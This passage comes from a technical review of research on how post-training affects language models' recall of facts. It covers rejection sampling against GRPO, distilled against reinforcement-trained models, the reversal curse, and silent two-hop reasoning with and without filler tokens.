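The mix of easy and hard questions may matter more. In each round of rejection sampling, Yang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept at most one. A question the model gets right 90 per cent of the time therefore almost always supplies a training example, while one it gets right 2 per cent of the time supplies one in about one round in ten. Easy questions dominate the training data, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the model learns least from them. GRPO, by contrast, ignores groups in which every answer is correct and gives rare successes more weight.

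Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had failed three times, so rejection sampling had few easy questions to train on. Rejection sampling and GRPO also become more alike on such hard questions. When one answer in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer only −0.26, so the correct answer influences the update far more than any single wrong answer. This could explain why discarding the wrong answers hurt performance so little, and why it hurt more on Yang and colleagues' mixed training sets.

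The two studies also differed in hyperparameter tuning and answer length. Zhang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each model, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments, rejection sampling on Llama peaked early and then collapsed, which better settings might have prevented. Yang and colleagues trained models to name a single entity, while Zhang and colleagues allowed long responses.

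Ma and Hewitt's comparison cannot isolate the effect of wrong answers, because their SFT on correct reasoning used only samples from the original model and so lacked both wrong answers and answers newly sampled during training. A decisive experiment would use Yang and colleagues' data, and both methods would draw new answers for every batch and give rare successes the same weight. The methods would then differ only in how they treat wrong answers.

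### Why distilled models recall less

Imitating another model's reasoning seems to help recall less than reinforcement learning does. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, including one distilled from R1. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Version | Medical codes, answer only | Medical codes, structured | PopQA, answer only | PopQA, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
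| Base | 22.1 | 40.4 | 28.1 | 29.9 |
| Instruct | 37.9 | 46.9 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| Distilled | 37.5 | 44.7 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| Reasoning (QwQ-32B) | 48.2 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 37.5 |

The distilled model did worse than QwQ-32B throughout. It did no better than the instruct model on medical codes, but slightly better on PopQA. The paper gives two scores for the instruct model on PopQA with the answer-only prompt, 25.2 and 30.2 per cent. QwQ-32B's lead on that prompt is 13.4 points using the lower score and 8.4 points using the higher one.

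The researchers read 40 of the distilled model's wrong responses. R1 typically works down the levels of a code, such as 81, 81.3 and 81.36, but the distilled model often stopped early or skipped the hierarchy. In 80 per cent of the responses, it wrote phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess. In the others, it switched between several options and chose a wrong one. The researchers did not compare these responses with wrong ones from QwQ-32B, so they cannot show that such failures are specific to distillation.

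Work on mathematics offers a possible explanation. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models could already carry out the steps that reasoning models use. They grouped sentences from a reasoning model's output by the model's internal activity, which gave categories such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activity that made it produce that kind of step.

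They then let the base model write, and used the reasoning model to determine when to steer it in one of these directions. For models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, this hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For distilled models, it closed about 11 per cent of the gap. The particular directions mattered, because when the researchers used random directions in two of the hybrids built for models trained by reinforcement learning, those hybrids did worse than the base models without steering.

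Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation adds steps from another model. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that their method failed to find the right directions. If their explanation is correct and applies to recall, a distilled model might imitate R1's search without adapting it to how it stores its own facts.

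One result makes that extension doubtful. QwQ-32B learned from reasoning examples before its reinforcement learning, and the hybrid method recovered only about 20 per cent of the model's gain, much as it did for the larger distilled models. Yet the model recalls facts better than the distilled version of the same base model, so the method does not seem to capture what makes QwQ-32B better at recall.

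### Activity for questions and statements

Zhang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. They took 100 medical codes and wrote each as a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15?") and as a statement that gives the description. They recorded the activity at the last token in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B and its post-trained versions. They then compared each version with the base model using cosine similarity:

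$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the lists of numbers that describe the two models' activity at that point. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and lower values mean that post-training changed the activity more. These are the averages over all layers:

| Version compared with the base model | Questions | Statements | Difference |
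|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.010 |
| Reasoning (QwQ-32B) | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.011 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.084 |

Questions changed more than statements in every version, which is the basis for Zhang and colleagues' claim that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions. The first version of the paper reported a much stronger contrast, with middle-layer similarities of 0.85 to 0.92 for statements and 0.65 to 0.73 for questions. In the revision, the reasoning model's middle layers average 0.951 for statements and 0.942 for questions.

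The revised figures give little support to the idea that reasoning training in particular improves access to facts. The difference between questions and statements is almost the same in QwQ-32B as in the instruct model, although QwQ-32B recalls more. This difference is about eight times as large in the distilled model, which recalls medical codes no better than the instruct model. A larger change in how a model handles questions therefore doesn't go with better recall.

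The change might reflect what the model is about to write rather than how well it recalls the fact. At the end of a question, a base model might continue with another question, whereas an assistant starts an answer, so their activity should differ there even if both can retrieve the fact equally easily. Measuring how strongly each layer already favours the correct description would test access to the fact more directly.

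## Reversed facts before and after post-training

A language model that recalls a fact in the order it learned it may fail when a question reverses that order. Take the training sentence "Ines Tolland is the composer of *Glass Harbour*", and write $A$ for the name and $B$ for the description. Leaving aside the words that join them, the training loss on this sentence is

$$-\log P_\theta(A) - \log P_\theta(B \mid A)$$

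Training makes the name more probable at the start of a sentence and the description more probable after the name. The question "Who composed *Glass Harbour*?" depends on $P_\theta(A \mid B)$, which does not appear in the loss. In a consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule would connect the two directions:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

But the network computes its predictions for the two orders from different inputs, and the loss does not require those predictions to obey this rule.

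Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, sketch a similar explanation in terms of weight updates. Training on the sentence may add information about *Glass Harbour* to the model's representation of Tolland. The weight update depends only on how well the model predicts the work from the name, so it does not directly train the representation of *Glass Harbour* to include information about Tolland.

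Some sentences have no valid reverse. For example, "Ines Tolland is a composer" does not imply that any given composer is Ines Tolland. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs an inverse relation that the original fact supports, and that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always provide one.

### The original experiments

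Berglund and colleagues first tested base models. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first, 30 that gave the description first and 30 that appeared in both orders, with 30 wordings for each order. The facts in both orders were there to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model in per cent:

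| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For facts that gave the name first, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct name after the description. At all four model sizes, this probability was indistinguishable from that of a random name in the training set, so repeated sampling probably would not have found the correct name either. Yet GPT-3 models of every size reversed a statement almost perfectly when the prompt contained it and three solved examples. This shows that they could carry out the inference, but not on facts they had learned in fine-tuning.

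The main evidence for chat models comes from real facts. GPT-4 named 79 per cent of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs. When the researchers asked it to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of the pairs. The two percentages have different bases because the researchers asked the reversed question only about parents that GPT-4 had already named. Its score in the original direction on those pairs is therefore 100 per cent by construction.

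Post-training could have contributed to the gap by teaching GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 base models. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so the asymmetry can arise without instruction tuning. Llama-1 and GPT-4 differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether post-training widens or narrows the asymmetry.

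### New facts in post-trained models

Later researchers taught new facts to models at different stages of post-training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), one of the models was the base version of Gemma 3 4B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a small instruct model, and Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already been through reasoning training. These are the results of ordinary fine-tuning on facts in one order, when the models answered without written reasoning:

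| Model | Stage at which it learned the facts | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | Base | 0.0 to 0.1 per cent correct |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | Near zero |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruct | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | Failed, even with 16 attempts |

The table compares different models on different facts, so it cannot show small effects of post-training. But if instruction tuning or reasoning training taught models a general ability to reverse new facts without writing out their reasoning, at least one of the last two models should have shown it.

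Practice on reversed questions does not seem to teach this ability either. In the knowledge manipulation part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on 100,000 invented biographies that always began with the person's name, then fine-tuned them on reversed questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy stayed near zero even when a question gave all six attributes, from birth date to employer, and asked only for a first name. Much larger models and 50 times as much data did not help. The models succeeded only when the pretraining biographies placed some attributes before the name.

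Ordinary instruction tuning can still raise scores on reversed questions by supplying the missing order. A training example that asks who composed *Glass Harbour* and answers "Ines Tolland" directly increases $P_\theta(A \mid B)$, so the improvement comes from new data, not better reasoning. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) deliberately supply the missing order by training on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. They report much better results on reversal tasks. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and many will never appear in both orders.

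Reinforcement learning without written reasoning has a different problem, because it can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. If the right name is no more probable than any other in a set of 120, a group of 16 answers will include it by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Rewarding that guess teaches the model one reversed fact, much as training on the correct answer would, but doesn't obviously help it reverse others.

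### Listing candidates and checking them

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the reversed step by listing composers and checking each one's works. In terms of Bayes' rule, it generates names according to something like $P(A)$, then chooses among them using $P(B \mid A)$, which training did increase.

If the model lists the right candidate with probability 0.6 and, having listed it, confirms it with probability 0.8, the probability of success is at most

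$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

The figure is an upper limit because the model may accept a wrong candidate before it reaches the right one. Suppose 22 wrong candidates come first and the model accepts each with probability 0.02. If it stops at the first candidate it accepts, its chance of success falls to $0.48 \times 0.98^{22}$, or about 0.31.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search in this way. They first taught it Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, with the facts about 60 of the 120 people given only in name-first order. A teacher model with access to the correct answers then wrote a few examples of reasoning that proposed and checked candidates. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini on these examples, trained it with reinforcement learning on reversed questions about 30 of the 60 people, and tested it on the other 30.

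The trained model did clearly better than the version with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and it did much worse than a model with all the training documents in its prompt. In one successful example, the answer was Dominic Mullins, a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, and the model went through 22 other people before reaching him. Even in this example, its recall in the learned direction was unreliable. It attributed the same mystery series to two different people and the discovery of the same ancient city to two others, although each description in the dataset belongs to one person.

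Listing was also unusually easy in this experiment because there were only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce random names from the set so that each had some chance of appearing. With 50 different guesses, a model choosing evenly from 120 names would list the right one 42 per cent of the time. With 10,000 composers to choose from and no further clues, it would list the right one 0.5 per cent of the time, and with a confirmation rate of 0.8 it would succeed at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

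Obscure facts are hard to reverse even with long reasoning, because the model is less likely to come up with the right name and less likely to recall the fact needed to confirm it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning recalled 84.6 per cent of its stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but 63.3 per cent from the least-viewed fifth. Stored facts are those the model could complete when given the preceding text of the article, so missing knowledge alone does not explain the gap.

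For some facts, a model can use a shortcut that needs no list. GPT-4 could rarely name the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* (0.8 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent for the next sentence). But Allen-Zhu and Li show that it can find the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for that number. This works because Bible texts online give verse numbers both before and after the verses. The method still depends on training text that contains the necessary link in the right order.

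Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second set of invented facts, about categories and their properties. Written reasoning helped a lot when the model could reach a reversed fact by chaining other facts in their learned order, and much less when it could not. On this set, the comparison models also went through reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. The reasoning model kept its advantage on separate facts that were not used in the reinforcement learning, so it had learned a way of searching that it could apply to other facts. However, no condition trained a model on the teacher's examples alone, so the experiment cannot separate the gain from imitation from the gain from reinforcement learning.

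### Current models with reasoning on and off

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* provides the most direct evidence on recent models. It takes facts from Wikipedia and calls a question reversed if its answer is the item that comes first in the article. For example, one article names the band Love and Money before Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped to form it. The direct question asks for the bassist, and the reversed question asks for the band.

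With reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74 per cent when the question was reversed. Turning reasoning on raised direct recall by about 12 points and reversed recall by about 19, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. This fits the idea that searching for a fact in written reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest.

GPT-5 may have learned the facts behind many of the reversed questions in both orders, so its high score without reasoning does not show that it can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. The order in one Wikipedia article is weak evidence of the order elsewhere, and a large body of text probably gives a band's name and its members in both orders.

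Reasoning also narrowed the gap in GPT-4.1, which was only told to reason step by step, but not in the Gemma 3 models. The benefit therefore doesn't require reasoning training, although such training may make it more reliable. The models differ too much in size and data to tell whether it does.

On multiple-choice questions, reversed versions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. The paper concludes that the models associate the two items in both directions and fail only to recall the association in one of them. A simpler explanation is that multiple choice supplies the candidates, so a model can read "Love and Money", recall its bassist in the learned direction and match him to the question. Good results on this format show that the model can check a candidate, which it could also do with a one-way association.

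### Fixes and what they imply

The failure is not an absolute limit of language models. Ma and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding statements that map a person to themselves, which they call an identity bridge. Their explanation concerns a network with a single layer, and a simplified version needs only one pair of items. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the item in the question and the rows for the item in the answer, with $A$ before $B$ in both. Training on the fact alone, or on the fact with the identities, requires

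$$M_{\text{fact}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{bridge}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the 1 at the bottom left is the learned fact, the other 1s are the identities, and $c$ is the strength of the reversed fact, which the data leave open. In this setting, gradient descent prefers the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For the fact alone the norm is $1 + |c|$, so the best choice is $c = 0$ and the model learns no reversal. With the identities, the norm is about 2.24 when $c = 0$ but only 2 when $c = 1$, so the same preference now fills in the reversed fact.

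Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. When they trained it only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", its accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero. When they added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, even though no training example asked for Bob's wife. This worked best when they repeated each original fact six times. The plain statement that Alice's name is Alice did not work. Accuracy approached 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, and fell to 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

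In this case, fine-tuning extends out-of-context reasoning in an instruct model. But every couple in the test had its own bridge statements in the training data, so the result does not show that the model learned to reverse facts in general. The successful wording also trains the model to produce a wife's name from a phrase that refers to her husband. If the model internally replaces "Alice's husband" with Bob, this is close to training on the reversed fact. Ordinary instruction data are unlikely to contain a bridge statement for each fact a user might ask about.

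The effect of name length agrees with an earlier result. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on invented facts that used a single learnable vector for each person or thing instead of a written name. The models learned to reverse new facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) of 0.81 to 0.98. They suggest that with ordinary names, a model fails to connect how it represents an entity when reading it with how it represents the same entity when predicting it.

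Other fixes change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a GLM model, whose original training included filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined how such fixes work. One of their methods shows the model a fact with parts masked and trains it to write out the full fact. When the masking sometimes covered the name that a reversed question would ask for, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45 per cent of the reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when the masking never covered that name, because the model had no practice in predicting it from the rest of the fact.

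They then compared the model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and the two were far apart. Given the change in activity from one fact to another, a simple linear classifier could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. This suggests that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, although a linear test could miss a more complex connection. If so, a better score on reversed questions after post-training may only mean that the model has gained more entries. These experiments do not compare stages of post-training, because the masking method used the instruct version of Gemma and ordinary fine-tuning used the base version.

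### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that tests the base, instruct and reasoning versions of one model on the same reversed facts, with written reasoning on and off. To run one, researchers could train a base model on several hundred invented facts, each stated in only one order, and then make two copies. They would instruction-tune one copy and give the other reasoning training, keeping the invented facts out of both post-training datasets. They would then ask all three versions every question in both orders, using the same solved examples, and count reversed answers only for facts that a version could recall in the learned order.

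In the silent test, accuracy alone could miss an effect of post-training, which might make the correct name more probable without making it the model's answer. The researchers should therefore also check whether the correct name has become more probable than a random one. If the model gave no correct reversed answers for 300 facts, they could be reasonably confident that its true success rate was below about 1 per cent. For written answers, they should record separately how often the model lists the right candidate and how often it then confirms it, because reasoning training might improve either.

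What an experiment tests also depends on when the model learns the new facts. Teaching them before post-training tests whether post-training improves a model's access to facts it already stores, while teaching them afterwards, as Chaudhry and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did, tests whether a post-trained model learns new facts in a form it can more easily reverse.

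## Two-hop questions and the source of silent reasoning

A two-hop question depends on two stored facts used in the right order, while a reversed question depends on only one. To name the laureate from the year of Taylor Swift's birth without writing anything first, a model must find 1989 and then use it to find Cela within one forward pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the model has to find the bridge entity, 1989, early enough for later layers to look up the second fact.

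Balesni and colleagues explain how this could go wrong. Earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If layer 10 holds Swift's birth year and layer 20 holds the 1989 laureate, the model can look up the year and then the laureate. If the layers are the other way round, the model finds the year only after it has passed the layer that holds the laureate. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model with no other problem should therefore answer at least half of its two-hop questions, and possibly more if it stores some facts in several places.

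Writing the year down avoids the problem, because the text "1989" enters the next forward pass at the first layer.

### Finding the bridge entity and then using it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, observed this process in a transformer with only eight layers, which they trained from scratch on symbols. (This is not the group that tested medical codes.) Each symbol stood for an entity with 20 facts, each linking it to another entity. The training data contained every fact on its own but only some of the two-hop combinations. Some facts therefore appeared both alone and inside two-hop questions ("practised" facts), while others appeared only alone ("unpractised" facts).

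| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model knew all the single facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failures. Its success depended on whether it had practised using the second fact as a second step.

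To see where the process failed, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activity as if it were the final layer's and shows which token it favours. By the fifth layer, the activity at the first relation strongly favoured the bridge entity. In the layers above, the probability of the final answer rose at the second relation. The researchers then replaced the activity for the bridge entity with activity for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, but later it often did not. Accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way wherever it appeared.

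This solves only the first half of the problem. When a model answers a single question about 1989, the lower layers can find "Cela" from the written year, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into output. Nothing in that training requires the upper layers to find Cela from an internal representation of 1989. The researchers tested this by fitting a linear map from the fifth layer's activity to the last layer's. The map was nearly perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers only translate an answer for single facts but have to look one up for two-hop questions.

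Two training changes helped with unpractised second facts. One was to train the upper layers on single facts presented as internal activity instead of words. The other was to loop the network, so activity passes through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that learned the second fact can use it with the bridge entity as their input. Looping gave good results on all four kinds of question.

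An eight-layer network trained on symbols differs from a commercial language model in many ways, although Zhang and colleagues report that looping also helped with real text. Their account fits what Karmim and colleagues found with biographies, where models combined facts only about people who had appeared in combined facts during pretraining.

### Invented facts and fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can teach full-sized models to combine facts silently. They invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity.

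They fine-tuned four post-trained models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and demonstrations of the two-hop question being answered, once with written reasoning and once without. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each item, this came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

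All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could combine them to answer the test questions well when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance.

A small improvement could have been missed by looking only at accuracy, so the researchers also measured the loss for the two open models. If fine-tuning had made the correct cities even slightly more probable, the loss on the correct answers would have been lower than on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. This failure is more complete than those in *Beyond Reasoning*, where a model that answered a single-fact question wrongly could often produce the right answer in some of its attempts.

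The researchers then tried to fix the suspected causes. To store the facts in a usable order, they trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice, because training on one kind of fact at a time makes a model forget the others. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the order of the facts across the layers can't have been the only obstacle.

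They also tried to make the model find the bridge entity. They added a second term to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is low when the tenth of Llama's 32 layers already represents the bridge entity. In one version, the layer's activity had to predict the spouse's name, and in another it had to resemble the vector with which the model reads that name. The model learned to satisfy the extra term on the training questions but not on the test questions, so it had memorised the spouses it was supposed to look up. Success might not have been enough anyway. As the researchers point out, the term rewards finding the bridge entity but not using it for the second lookup.

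### When the models succeeded

The models could answer silently when the two facts of each triplet appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a document containing Russ, Hay and Showing teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. If so, the model can skip the bridge entity, and the result is little evidence about whether it can combine separate facts. Unrelated text between the two facts could lower the accuracy, but the loss stayed better than chance. The models could also answer silently when the prompt included both facts among facts from ten other triplets, but then they didn't have to recall anything from their weights.

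The more informative success came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct about 20 invented facts at a time, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as what year that person's favourite language was released. They used 17 such sets and 63 kinds of two-hop question. Llama recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without written reasoning, well above chance.

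No web page could have linked these fictional people to the answers, so the model must have combined the facts itself. Composability seems to be roughly 30 per cent (20 divided by 65), minus whatever the model got right by guessing. The researchers also found that differences in learning rate, training length or the number of wordings could not explain why the model combined these facts but failed to combine two invented ones.

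Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising, because if facts learned in fine-tuning were unsuitable for silent reasoning, one invented fact should have been enough to cause failure. They propose that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. Learning that Russ married Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the model may represent the two differently.

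In the eight-layer network, only the second fact needed practice in combination with others, which may explain why a real second fact helps. A model has probably met a well-known programming language in many pretraining sentences that refer to it indirectly, so it may have learned to look up facts about the language from an internal representation. Hay's birthplace, by contrast, appeared only in the fine-tuning data, always beside Hay's name. The experiment always paired a new first fact with a real second one. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when the first fact is real and the second is new.

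### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

These results are good evidence about SFT. A model trained on 450 correct two-hop answers with no written reasoning, each in 30 wordings, did not learn to combine other new facts. All four models had already been instruction-tuned, and that training had not given them a general ability to combine facts they learned later either. However, the mixture of data may have affected the result. Every bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop question, and earlier work on small models found that the ratio of single facts to two-hop questions affects whether a model learns to combine facts or memorises the answers.

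The experiments did not include reinforcement learning. It would probably have the same problem with the fully invented facts as with reversed facts. The correct city was no more probable than the others, so training could reinforce only lucky guesses.

When the second fact is real rather than invented, a model may already answer some two-hop questions correctly. If it has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 97 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning could then make correct answers more common, as it did for single facts in *Beyond Reasoning*. It is not known whether this would also help with two-hop questions outside the training set, and we can't infer this from Balesni and colleagues' failure with SFT on invented facts.

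### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

When both facts are real, a model may have learned the answer to a two-hop question from a single page. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SOCRATES benchmark, which was built to exclude such cases. One question in it is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The benchmark leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess or answer from a partial match.

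The best models' performance on the remaining questions varied widely with the type of bridge entity. Composability reached 80 per cent when the bridge entity was a country but only 5 per cent when it was a year, as in the Swift question. The models constructed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of question with higher composability, which fits the mechanism in the eight-layer network. It is less clear why years are so much harder. Pretraining text may give models more practice at reaching facts through an unnamed country than through an unnamed year.

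This spread makes an average composability score hard to interpret. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 country questions and 100 year questions. At the rates above, it answers 85 of the 200, a composability of 42.5 per cent. If post-training then improves its recall so that it knows both facts for another 100 country questions, it answers 165 of 300, and its composability rises to 55 per cent even though its rate on each kind of question is unchanged. Comparisons between stages of training should therefore report each kind separately.

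SOCRATES also found that silent two-hop reasoning emerged during pretraining. A model can therefore acquire the ability to combine some facts without post-training, though post-training could still strengthen it.

### Two, three and four hops in recent models

A harder set of questions starts from an integer and chains up to four facts. A two-hop question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. (Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937.) A three-hop question might ask for the day of the month on which a laureate chosen in this way was born. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly without written reasoning:

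| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that followed the question with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. GPT-4's scores are the best it achieved with filler, with the question repeated, or with neither. The tester wrote the start of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, and its score is less certain than the others because the model has no setting to turn reasoning off.

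Better knowledge alone cannot explain how much models have improved since GPT-4, which scored 9.7 per cent. If GPT-4 had combined facts as well as Gemini 3 Pro, with a composability of at least 0.60, that score would mean it had learned both facts for at most about 16 per cent of the questions. It had surely learned both for more than that, since many of the questions concern atomic numbers, Nobel laureates and the ages at which famous people died.

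The gap between the two newer models is less robust. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52 per cent on two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53. Much of Gemini's lead on the full set may therefore come from better recall of less prominent facts, such as the winners of particular awards.

Gemini's three-hop score is close to what its two-hop score predicts. If each link between facts succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the model should correctly answer 36 per cent of three-hop questions and about 22 per cent of four-hop questions. It scored 34 per cent on three hops. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The longer questions may use harder facts, but the sudden drop is what we would expect if the forward pass ran out of layers before the fourth lookup.

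Looking facts up in the prompt seems to take fewer layers than recalling them from the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions correctly when the prompt included tables with every fact it needed and repeated both the tables and the problem. So recalling each fact from the weights adds to the difficulty that comes from the number of steps.

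Although Opus 4.5 is stronger overall than the older Opus 4, it also did worse on the two-hop questions that required recall. The reason is unknown because Anthropic has not disclosed enough about how the two models differ in size, data and post-training.

### Sums that a model can write but not use

Another comparison is between recalling several facts and using one fact to find the next. Adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Leonhard Euler died requires two facts, but a model can look them up in parallel. Naming the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two recalled numbers requires one more lookup, which cannot start until the model has the sum.

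| Task, with no written reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of two facts | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| Name the element with that atomic number | 7.3 | 36.0 |

Both models almost certainly know the periodic table, but Opus 4.5, which could usually state such a sum, could hardly ever name the element with that atomic number. One question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, element 82. Opus 4.5 never gave it in 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it about 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without.

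The element questions leave atomic numbers out of the facts to be added, but this slight difference between the two sets is unlikely to account for a fall from 86 to 7 per cent. Either the sum becomes available too late in the forward pass or, as Balesni and colleagues suggest for the bridge entity, the model has it in a form suited to output but not to another lookup. This is an important limit on out-of-context reasoning, because a model that can state something immediately may still be unable to reason from it immediately.

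### What filler can add

Filler had a large effect on the hop questions:

| Model and question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, two hops | 17 | 31 |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18 | 34 |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well. As with single facts, filler lets the model compute more in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain of lookups. The model might find the bridge entity earlier at one of the extra positions, or combine several weak attempts.

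The most capable models gained the most, which could be due to either reasoning training or better pretraining. Repetition can also make up for a lack of solved examples. Without examples, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent on the sums with no repetition and 84.7 per cent when the prompt repeated the question five times.

### Perplexity and no-CoT ability

Evidence on models released since then comes mainly from broader tests of no-CoT ability. The best predictor of that ability so far is how well the base model predicts text, usually measured by its log perplexity.

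OpenAI's study linked no-CoT ability to perplexity and architecture, and it linked control over the written reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Its summary reports no other effect of reinforcement learning, but it also doesn't report that reinforcement learning leaves no-CoT ability unchanged.

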